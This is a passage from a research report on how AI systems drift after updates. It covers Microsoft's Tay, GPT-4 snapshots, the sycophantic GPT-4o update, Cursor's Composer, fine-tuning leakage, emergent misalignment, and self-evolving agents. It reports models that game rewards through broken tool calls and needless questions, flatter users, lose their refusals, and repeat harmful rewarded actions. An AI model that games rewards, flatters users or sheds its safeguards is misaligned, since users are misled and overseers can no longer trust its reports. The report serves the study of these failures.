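### Tay: learning or repetition?

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for people aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Prospect, its publicity promised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day it had denied the Holocaust and praised Hitler, and Microsoft had taken it offline. The company's first statement, quoted in Snopes' *the saga of twitter bot tay* (2016), called Tay a machine learning project and presented the offensive posts as a side effect of learning: "As it learns, some of its responses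 are inappropriate".

If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would repeat whatever came next. The Verge, a technology news site, searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of this kind. *Repeat After Me*, by flyingpenguin, cites that search in arguing that users had exploited a back door and had not changed the bot. On that account the copied tweets were not drift, because repeating a sentence on request does not affect what Tay says to the next user.

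Tay would have drifted if it had stored those sentences and reused them in other conversations. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) first reported that Tay had done this, but withdrew the claim after a search turned up no evidence. The blogger later added a Business Insider report that only some of the offensive comments came from requests to repeat.

The dispute is harder to settle for those other comments. The Guardian describes a user who had a long and fairly dull conversation with Tay, then asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. Nobody had dictated that sentence, though flyingpenguin dismisses it as one of only a couple of illogical exchanges found among nearly 100,000 tweets. It could reflect what other users had been saying to Tay that day. It could equally have come from text that Microsoft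 used to build Tay before release, in which case Tay didn't learn it from the public. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting and ended up generating such remarks itself, but that sequence fits either explanation.

To find out whether Tay had changed, someone would have to put the same questions to the version from before release and the version from a day later. Only Microsoft could have done that. The public tweets all date from after release, so they provide no baseline for comparison.

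Whatever tests Microsoft ran before launch did not prevent strangers from dictating Tay's tweets. A check on what Tay learned would not have helped either, because Tay could tweet a user's words to everyone else without storing them. Catching those words required a check on outgoing tweets. Microsoft deleted many of the tweets and switched Tay off. The bot came back briefly, posted a boast about smoking drugs in front of police officers, and went offline again. According to the BBC's *Tay*, Microsoft was then keeping the bot off Twitter for the foreseeable future.

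### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

OpenAI gives software developers access to dated copies of its models, called snapshots. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 the same questions. In the first version of their study, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March snapshot was right 97.6% of the time and the June snapshot 2.4%. Many outlets reported these figures, including Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

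All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) therefore tested 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. They found that the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither could do the task. The March snapshot listed the divisors to try, then gave a result without doing the divisions.

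Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composites. On the mixed set of 1,000 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June figure reflects the same behaviour as before, since the snapshot got 499 of the 500 composites right but only 12 of the 500 primes (2.4%).

To reach the March figure, the snapshot must have got about 70% of the composites right if it again got 97.6% of the primes right, so it probably wasn't always guessing "prime". The difference probably comes from the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a divisor below 30. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those are even or end in 5. A model that called a number composite only if it was even or ended in 5 would score about 84% on the mixed set.

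That does not prove that the March snapshot worked this way. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou read eight of its answers closely, they judged the reasoning mostly sound, and seven of the eight conclusions were correct. But a score of 84% is weak evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes, so the fall to 51% is weak evidence that it lost that ability.

The way GPT-4 answered had certainly changed. When prompted to think step by step, it wrote an average of 638 characters per answer in March and about four in June, the length of "[No]". Asking for steps raised accuracy by 24.4 percentage points in March and by 0.1 in June.

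A programming test shows the gap between behaviour and ability more clearly. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave 50 easy problems to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and submitted the answers, unedited, to a website that runs code and checks the results. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had wrapped its code in quotation marks that chat windows use for formatting, so the website could not run it. When the researchers removed the extra text, 52% of the March answers and 70% of the June answers passed. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code. The update would still have caused failures for a company whose software fed GPT-4's answers directly into another program.

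The drop in accuracy also understated how many answers had changed. On questions from the US medical licensing examination, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Negative flips, where a right answer became wrong, must therefore have made up between 4.2% and 8.2% of all questions, depending on how many of the other changes were corrections.

Some answers would have changed without an update. To measure this, the researchers ran the opinion survey twice on each snapshot of GPT-3.5, an older model. Its answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot, while 27% of its opinions changed between the two snapshots. This check resembles the numerical floor, except that it also includes the randomness with which the model picks its words.

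Some changes may have been intentional. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and the success rate of a well-known trick for getting round its refusals fell from 78% to 31%. Chen, Zaharia and Zou thought OpenAI had probably strengthened the model's safeguards. If so, the increase in refusals was not drift, though the same update might have caused drift elsewhere. The share of the opinion survey's questions that GPT-4 answered also fell over the same period, from 97.6% to 22.1%. Without knowing what OpenAI wanted, an outsider cannot tell whether that drop was intended or a side effect.

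In July 2023, OpenAI staff wrote that most of its metrics had improved but that performance on some tasks might get worse, according to an article that the Genetic Literacy Project republished. The software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined but complained about the lack of release notes. He asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways" (Willison, 2023).

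OpenAI did not withdraw the June version. Developers could keep using the March snapshot, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that the company kept snapshots for only a few months. Customers who depended on the old behaviour could postpone the change but eventually had to rewrite their prompts.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

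OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including fresher data and better use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

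An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the reward, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.62. If it counts for 40%, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.74, so training now favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

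Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the candidate's abilities and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might cause. None of the tests measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it.

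The A/B test was also weak because OpenAI measures, among other things, how often users press thumbs up or thumbs down in such tests, and the update had been trained on the same feedback. If users reward flattery, training on their reactions produces more of it, and a test based on those reactions counts the increase as an improvement, however many users it includes.

Some of the staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures than to their unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

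The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (confident false statements) can now block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI described a more formal process, with one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI also now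 prepares safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough.

An operator that stops every update a tester finds slightly odd will also stop good ones, since any real change in manner feels unfamiliar at first. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, and has not published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

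### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor can replace its Composer model several times a day, whereas OpenAI had days to watch one update. Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026 how each round works. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from programmers' sessions with the current version and converts the programmers' reactions into rewards, which it uses to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if it finds no significant regression.

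The technical purpose of the speed is to train the model on reactions to itself, or to a model very close to it. Older data would make training more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. The new version's edits stayed in the programmers' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users or a margin of error.

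Cursor is more open about two ways Composer gamed its reward. In the first, Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail and thereby avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer questions. This was harder to recognise because a good assistant also asks questions when a request is unclear. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary questions, and the rate at which Composer edited code fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall while monitoring the model in use and changed the reward.

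This habit could also raise a published measure, the share of Composer's edits that programmers keep. Suppose programmers make 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones, and keep 90% of Composer's edits on the easy requests and 40% on the risky ones. If Composer attempts all 100, they keep 80 edits, or 80%. If it answers the risky requests with questions, they keep 72 of 80 edits, or 90%, but end up with less working code. Cursor does not report whether this affected its A/B test, but the share of edits kept is hard to interpret without the number attempted.

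Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulated exercise, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real programmers want their code to work and soon complain if it does not, so each attempt at gaming becomes in effect a bug report. This is plausible for programming, where a failure is usually visible, but much less convincing for advice. The people whom GPT-4o flattered had no program to run that would reveal a bad answer, and at first they seemed to like the answers.

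Cursor's tests check whether each candidate is worse than the version before it, so frequent releases could also allow the slow decline that the FDA's patient-monitor plan guards against. At one release every five hours, there could be 33 in a week, each with a loss too small for a single test to detect. The two habits that Cursor describes were noticed because they damaged the product's main function, which its staff watch closely.

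### Missing comparisons and selective disclosure

The cause of each change is hard to establish from these records because there was seldom a control group, meaning a copy of the system without the suspected cause. Carnegie Mellon did not run a second NELL with its early mistakes removed, so nobody can say how much of the fall from 90% to 57% came from earlier errors causing later ones. OpenAI changed several things at once and said only that they may have contributed. To find out whether the thumbs signal caused the change, OpenAI would have to train the same update without that signal and compare the two.

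An A/B test has a control group, but it shows only whether the new version did better on what the operator measured during the test. OpenAI's comparison was sound within those limits and still led to the wrong decision. An A/B test also compares two whole versions, so it does not show which of the changes between them made the difference.

The operators also decide what becomes public. NELL's makers were unusually open and published all its beliefs and the judges' verdicts on the samples. For GPT-4o and Composer, nearly everything known about the causes comes from the company that made the mistake. OpenAI's two statements contain no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became, and Cursor chose which two cases of gaming to describe. Both companies deserve credit for publishing these accounts, but outsiders cannot check them.

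Of the five, only the GPT-4 comparison was done systematically by outside researchers, which was possible only because OpenAI still offered both snapshots. When a company replaces a model without keeping the old one available, nobody outside can repeat the test. Because Chen, Zaharia and Zou published their prompts and the models' answers, Narayanan and Kapoor were able to find the flaw in the prime-number test within weeks.

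We also can't calculate from such cases how often updates go wrong, because we know neither the number of failures nor the number of updates. People write about failures, while an update that changed only what it should have leaves little to report. An update that did subtle harm may have gone unnoticed.

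## Experiments on updates to a model's weights

An experiment can compare a model before and after an update. Most public records lack this comparison. Researchers keep a copy of the current model, train another copy on one narrow subject, and ask both the same questions. If their answers differ by more than numerical noise can explain, the update caused the difference.

To measure leakage, Usama and Qadir collected 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. They counted the option letter to which a model gave the highest probability as its answer. They updated six models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, concentrating on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before each training run, they logged a digital fingerprint of the declared scope so that nobody could change the scope afterwards to fit the result.

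### A medical update and its effect on other subjects

For the medical update, Usama and Qadir trained a LoRA adapter on 2,000 medical exam questions. The declared scope was medical questions, which made up 18.4% of the test pool. Qwen's accuracy on these rose by 2.2 percentage points, and 22.1% of its medical answers changed. Outside that scope, 9.9% of its answers also changed. This leakage was about fourteen times the numerical floor of 0.7%. In a second training run with a different random seed, leakage was 8.4%.

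Most of the changed answers were outside medicine because most of the questions were. Of 1,000 typical questions, about 184 are medical, and the update changes the answers to 41 of those and 81 of the other 816. Only a third of the changed answers were therefore in medicine, where Usama and Qadir had declared the update would have its effect.

The average score barely reflects this. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the non-medical answers switched between right and wrong. Per 1,000 non-medical questions, about 44 answers were corrected, 33 became wrong, and 22 changed from one wrong option to another. The corrections and new errors largely cancel out in the average, but the corrections don't help a person who had relied on one of the 33 answers that became wrong.

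The other updates followed the same procedure. One trained the models on 2,000 legal questions, one taught them a new rule for sorting news, and one gave them 400 false claims to adopt as facts.

| Model and update | Answers changed inside the scope | Answers changed outside it (leakage) | Outside answers that switched between right and wrong | Net change in outside accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
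| Qwen, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Qwen, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 7.4% | +0.2 |
| Qwen, news rule | 23.7% | 21.8% | 18.0% | −10.5 |
| Qwen, 400 edits | 87.6% | 98.1% | 81.8% | −68.2 |
| Llama, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 12.6% | +0.8 |
| Llama, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 11.8% | −0.5 |
| Llama, news rule | 25.4% | 30.5% | 23.7% | −11.0 |
| Llama, 400 edits | 91.9% | 81.3% | 65.8% | −52.0 |

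Usama and Qadir found the same pattern in ten models that other developers had fine-tuned and published. Between 6 and 14% of answers differed from the original model's, while accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points. In a version of Llama adapted to Russian, 14.1% of answers to the English test questions changed.

### Rules that the models learned too broadly

The news rule was to file science and technology articles under business. Training on it raised the share of these articles filed under business by about 83 percentage points on both models. But the training questions always listed business as option C and science and technology as option D, so "choose C instead of D" fitted the examples as well as the intended rule did, and the models partly learned this letter rule. On questions outside news, 82 to 84% of the answers that changed moved to C, and none moved to D.

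Usama and Qadir then shuffled the options in each training example. The models still learned to refile the articles, but they no longer lost accuracy elsewhere. Leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama. Much of the original damage therefore came from a flaw in the training questions, but leakage after the correction was still more than ten times the numerical floor.

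The 400 edits went wrong in a similar way. One such edit might change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Every training example taught an answer that the model had treated as false, so the examples also fitted a much simpler rule, which was to avoid whatever answer the model would otherwise have given. Qwen applied that rule nearly everywhere, changing 98.1% of its answers outside the scope. Its accuracy there fell to 7.6%, far below the 28.6% expected from guessing.

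Adding 400 true facts to the training data made the simpler rule fail on half the examples. Leakage dropped to 12.1% on Qwen and 32.1% on Llama, but the edits also worked less often. On Qwen, the share of test questions answered with the new "fact" rose by 29 percentage points instead of 71. Qwen still changed 30.3% of its answers to closely related questions, such as where some other landmark stands, and 11.4% of the rest.

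Two specialised editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, did better on Qwen. Both calculate a change to a few of the model's layers instead of training the model on examples. On Qwen they leaked 2.4% and 3.6% while raising the use of the new facts by about 56 points. On Llama they leaked between 7.7% and 18.2%, depending on the method and its settings.

The university's update carries the same risk, because the answer in every training example is five days. Staff would need to add examples about postgraduates and late coursework, where the answer is three days.

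### Which answers change

Updates mostly changed answers where the incumbent had assigned nearly equal probability to its top two options. After the medical and legal updates, 50 to 60% of these near-ties outside the scope changed. Where the incumbent had assigned its chosen option about 3,000 times the probability of the next, only 0.1 to 0.4% of answers changed. The news rule was more disruptive because it also changed confident answers.

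Many of the same answers changed whatever the training was about, so a description of the update was a poor guide to its side effects. When a medical or legal update changed answers outside its subject, 74 to 85% of those answers also changed in at least two other updated models. Usama and Qadir asked a language model which questions fell within each update's stated subject, and separately measured how closely each question resembled the training examples. Neither method was much better than chance at predicting which outside answers would change. A pilot run of the same training, with a quarter of the steps, predicted them well in seven of eight cases.

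The results for the 400 edits suggest that the university's regression suite should include questions that resemble the new rule. It also needs questions on unrelated subjects, especially those where the incumbent model only slightly prefers its answer to another.

To compare updates, Usama and Qadir calculated the average KL divergence between incumbent and candidate on questions outside the scope. They did this for 256 trained variants, covering every model and training method in the study. Ranking the variants by KL divergence gave almost the same order as ranking them by leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be identical order). Some correlation is expected, because both figures come from the same option probabilities, and an answer can change only if the update shifts those probabilities enough to close the gap between the top two options. But the correlation also held within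 each model and each training method, so it does not come merely from mixing weak updates with strong ones.

Average KL divergence is still too coarse to replace a direct count, because variants with an average between 0.01 and 0.03 nats leaked from 1.4% to 5.2%. It is mainly useful as a training target, since a developer can penalise divergence directly, as anchoring does.

### Training methods, model size and repeated updates

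Leakage also occurred when Usama and Qadir trained all the weights, so restricting training to a small adapter was not the cause. The amount depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The medical update on Qwen leaked 6.1% at the lowest of three rates and 12.7% at the highest, where it also made the model worse at medicine. For the news rule on Llama, leakage rose from 22.7% to 71.0%. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did not help either, with leakage of 9.0% for the medical update on Qwen and 34.1% for the news rule.

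Reinforcement learning produced less leakage than supervised updates with the same learning rate and number of steps. The model sampled eight option letters for each question and received a reward when it picked the right one. Leakage was lower in all eight matched comparisons, ranging from 5.0% to 27.3%, against 8.4% to 32.6% for the supervised updates. The results varied a good deal by chance. The news rule on Qwen leaked 19.7% in one run and 8.6% in another that differed only in its random seed.

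Leakage was lowest after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which the model writes out a solution to a maths problem and a program checks the final number. Qwen and Llama leaked only 0.8 to 2.0%. However, this was partly because they learned little from the training. They could already solve most of the problems, and their accuracy on a separate maths test rose by at most 1.9 points.

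Larger models leaked less with the medical update, but not reliably with the news rule. In the Qwen family, medical leakage fell from 15.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to about 7% at 72 billion. Leakage from the news rule was lower at 32 billion parameters (7 to 10%) than at 72 billion (14 to 15%). Even the largest model's leakage was at least 16 times its numerical floor.

Leakage also built up when Usama and Qadir applied medical, legal, news and factual updates, each on top of the last. By the end, 19.0% of Qwen's answers and 41.1% of Llama's to questions outside all four declared scopes differed from the original models' answers. When they applied the updates in a different order, Qwen's figure peaked at 56.3%.

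### From option letters to open-ended chat

People who use an assistant see its written answers, not the probabilities it assigns to each option. When Usama and Qadir let the models write their answers to multiple-choice questions, the updates changed 9.1% to 35.2% of the answers, compared with a floor of at most 0.5%. Some of these changes were format failures, where the updated model no longer reached an answer within the length limit.

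The gap was wider on short factual questions without answer options, where the medical and news updates changed the substance of 31 to 61% of answers, against a floor of about 5%. The checkable maths training also had a larger effect on these questions. It improved the smallest Qwen model's maths accuracy by 8.1 points and leaked only 3.4% on multiple-choice questions, but it changed the substance of 36.3% of that model's factual answers, against a floor of 5.9%.

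The method is limited on long replies because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the rest of the reply. This can happen at hundreds of points in a 256-token reply, compared with one in a multiple-choice answer.

Usama and Qadir gave Qwen and Llama 2,000 opening messages from real conversations and asked a larger model whether pairs of replies had the same substance. Without any update, processing the messages in different batches changed the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's replies and 11.4% of Llama's, so nobody could use this comparison to certify that an update changed at most 5% of replies.

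Running both versions with identical batches removes that source of noise, but replies can still change for reasons other than training. When Usama and Qadir made a tiny random change to the weights without any training, 23 to 28% of replies changed in substance, even with matching batches. The real updates changed 40 to 51%, so they clearly had an effect beyond the noise, but the experiment cannot show which changes the training caused. The figures also depend on the larger model's judgement, which Usama and Qadir did not check against people's.

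### Fifteen kinds of behaviour

A changed answer about law or science is not necessarily a change in conduct. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, looked at conduct more directly. They took four Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained them to solve maths problems or write programs, and tested 15 dimensions of alignment before and after. The dimensions fall into six groups:

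- safety (refusing harmful requests, and resisting tricks that get round refusals)
- factuality (truthfulness and hallucination)
- stability of opinions (consistency and sycophancy)
- social harm (toxicity and stereotyping)
- controllability (six tests, including willingness to accept correction or shutdown and the desire for power)
- following instructions

The maths and programming data were not meant to alter any of these. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, still moved the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, ignoring direction. Safety, factuality and controllability moved most. Using a margin of five points, Elcock and colleagues classed 18 of 60 scores (15 for each model) as shifted, 32 as equivalent to the original and 10 as unclear.

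Individual scores fell by as much as 26 points and rose by as much as 18. Thirty scores got worse and 28 improved. Most of these changes would have cancelled out in an overall alignment score, as they did in overall accuracy for the medical update. Scores on the narrower tests that make up each dimension changed even more, by up to 67.6 points.

Stopping training early would probably not have prevented the shifts. One Qwen model trained on maths had already lost 7.4 points on following instructions by the first checkpoint, and 11.8 by the end. Some scores, such as sycophancy, worsened early and then partly recovered.

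Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards moved the scores by only 1.53 points on average. Of the 60 scores, 47 were equivalent to the original and three had shifted. All three shifts were in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which became harder to trick and less likely to endorse stereotypes but hallucinated considerably more.

The comparison between the two methods is not entirely fair. For maths, the supervised runs used four times the learning rate and more than twice as many steps, and the reinforcement learning included a small penalty for KL divergence from the original model. Each combination of model, method and task was also run only once. Usama and Qadir's matched comparison used equal learning rates and steps and still favoured reinforcement learning, though it too included a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning's advantage is therefore fairly well supported, but the size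 of that advantage is still uncertain.

Elcock and colleagues also added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning on two 3-billion-parameter models. The weakest penalty made little difference. The strongest, ten times as large, cut the average movement from 4.68 points to 2.29 and the number of shifted scores from 32 to 13 out of 112. It pulled the models back towards their original behaviour whether a change was good or bad, so it also undid some improvements.

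The models' internal activity also changed. For seven of the dimensions, the researchers fed each model pairs of opposite examples, such as a power-seeking choice and a neutral one, and measured how far apart the resulting activity was. Supervised fine-tuning often brought the two closer together, and the amount of movement correlated with the change in behaviour, with absolute values between 0.57 and 0.95. This is early evidence that a program could check a model's internal features after each update, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes. However, the correlation was negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so the program would first have to be calibrated for each behaviour to interpret a given movement.

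### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task sometimes makes it behave badly in many other areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then suggested violence as a way to get money and called for the end of humanity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was labelled as material for a security course. Later experiments produced emergent misalignment by training models on incorrect advice, and through reinforcement learning in which models exploited flaws in their reward, as Cursor's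 Composer did.

Domingues and colleagues have since tested eight models on 13 training datasets, scoring eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They express each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for the recent Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8's low score may not mean that it is safer, because its unusual design leaves much of the network out of an adapter's reach. Ministral had also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. A single rate again hid harmful changes. Averaged over the eight models, training on the insecure code scored zero on the original eight questions, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18.

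Researchers disagree about why training a model on narrow bad examples makes it misaligned more broadly. Nadaf argues that the model already contains something like a reckless character, and that bad examples bring it out. Blocking the internal activity associated with this character throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random activity of the same size had no effect. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, and the experiment covered only one model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the spread is unexpected given the model before fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues note that the rival explanations rest on different models and data, so nobody can yet test them against each other.

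The 400 edits may carry a related risk because they train a model against its own beliefs, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports can cause misalignment. The paper also describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which, after common remedies such as diluting the bad data or adding harmless training afterwards, a model passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training.

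### Where the studies agree, and what multiple-choice tests miss

All these experiments showed that training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others, and that averages hide much of the change. Models trained on the same data also differed greatly, so an operator cannot assume that an update that worked well on one model will work well on another.

The evidence on refusals is less consistent. Elcock and colleagues found that safety was among the areas that changed most, but Usama and Qadir found that the medical update changed only 1.4 to 2.1% of refusals on 720 unsafe requests, not far above a floor of 0.3 to 1.0%. Differences in training could explain this, since the medical update taught a small adapter to produce single letters, while the maths and programming runs adjusted every weight to reproduce whole solutions. The small change in the medical study does not justify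 leaving refusals out of a regression suite.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to count, but the tests miss much of what an assistant does, and cannot detect a colder tone, a missing warning or a model that stops asking for clarification. Nine of the 15 alignment dimensions relied on comparing the probabilities of fixed options. A model that picks "I would accept being shut down" from two choices might act differently as an agent in the middle of a task. The toxicity test measured how well a model told toxic statements from harmless ones, which is weak evidence of whether it writes abuse itself.

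None of the training data came from people using a released assistant, either. The updates had a known purpose and clean examples, usually no more than a few thousand. Feedback from the public would be messier, and the people giving it might have no particular idea of how broadly it should apply.

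## Experiments on agents that rewrite their memory and tools

Researchers chose the training material in the experiments on weight updates, but an agent that learns from its own work produces much of that material itself. It can also change its behaviour without any weight update, by saving a lesson, writing a new tool or rearranging its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows to complete a task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases where this kind of learning leads to unintended harmful behaviour. They looked for it in the agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow.

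### Four routes to misevolution

The table gives their main results. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests an agent declines, and the attack success rate is the share it carries out.

| What changed | Agent and measure | Before | After | With a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero (7 billion parameters), safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, refusal rate | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
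| Memory | SE-Agent, attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Tools the agent wrote | Average of eight models, unsafe handling of a second task | No baseline | 65.5% | Not tested |
| Tools from the internet | Qwen3-235B, refusal of malicious code | No baseline | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | AFlow, refusal rate | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | AFlow, attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

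In Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them, and trains on the results. Every version that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Some of these models had never gone through a developer's alignment stage, so they had fewer trained refusals to lose.

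SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising the kinds of task it recently failed. It is a more worrying case because it refused harmful instructions before this practice and carried them out afterwards. It also stopped avoiding phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords.

SE-Agent (a different system, despite the name) writes computer code and learns through memory alone. It worked through a set of real software problems three times and recorded strategies from its attempts. Before this, the model refused nearly all requests for harmful programs. With the strategies in its prompt, the same model refused barely half, and about a quarter of the requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack. However, the experiment compared only an empty memory with a full one, so it is unclear whether the drop in refusals came from the content of these strategies or whether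 any long block of coding advice placed before a request would have the same effect.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which certain actions had earned good feedback. They then gave seven models new cases where the same action would be wrong. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, each repeated it in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model took the wrong action. In one case, a medical agent reassured a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

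Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a 100-round simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for the first 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed. Each check used only ten test queries, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the agent's logs support this explanation.

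The remedy for memory was to insert a sentence telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. This helped with harmful code and cut the repetition of bad shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%. Comparing it with another inserted sentence would show whether the wording mattered. *ContextEcho* (2026) made a similar comparison in long coding sessions. A short reminder of the assistant's identity and output format improved compliance with strict formats by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo with the same structure did just as well.

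Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive file and could save the program it wrote. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain a path leading into protected system files. The share of second tasks handled unsafely ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Some failures came from flaws in the saved tool, and others occurred because the agent skipped a check when using a sound tool. In another case, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records, leaving in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The experiment had no baseline without saved tools, so it shows that agents reuse unsafe code but not that reuse makes them less safe.

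The agents were even worse at judging other people's code. Shao and colleagues created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in eight popular software projects, then asked six models to turn the projects into tools. No model refused more than 7.28% of the samples. When instructed to assess safety first, two models refused about 69%. But all 371 samples were malicious, so the test cannot show how many safe projects an agent would reject under the same instruction. Models judge code poorly from the start, and this weakness becomes a lasting change in behaviour when the agent saves the tool, so new tools have to be screened before they are saved.

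AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, may have reduced refusals simply by making the agent choose among several answers. It spent 20 rounds improving the agent's performance on ordinary programming problems. At first, the model wrote one answer. By the end, it made three separate attempts, and a further step chose among them, favouring detailed answers. When a request called for code that contacts an attacker's server, this step chose a version that made contact over one that only printed a message. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three would refuse only 4.8% of the time. Always choosing an answer that wasn't a refusal, when there was one, could therefore account for the whole fall in refusals to 5.6%. This is a rough estimate because attempts at the same request are not independent, but it suggests that an operator should retest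 refusals even after a change that touches neither the model nor its memory.

### Rewards for abandoning a trained habit

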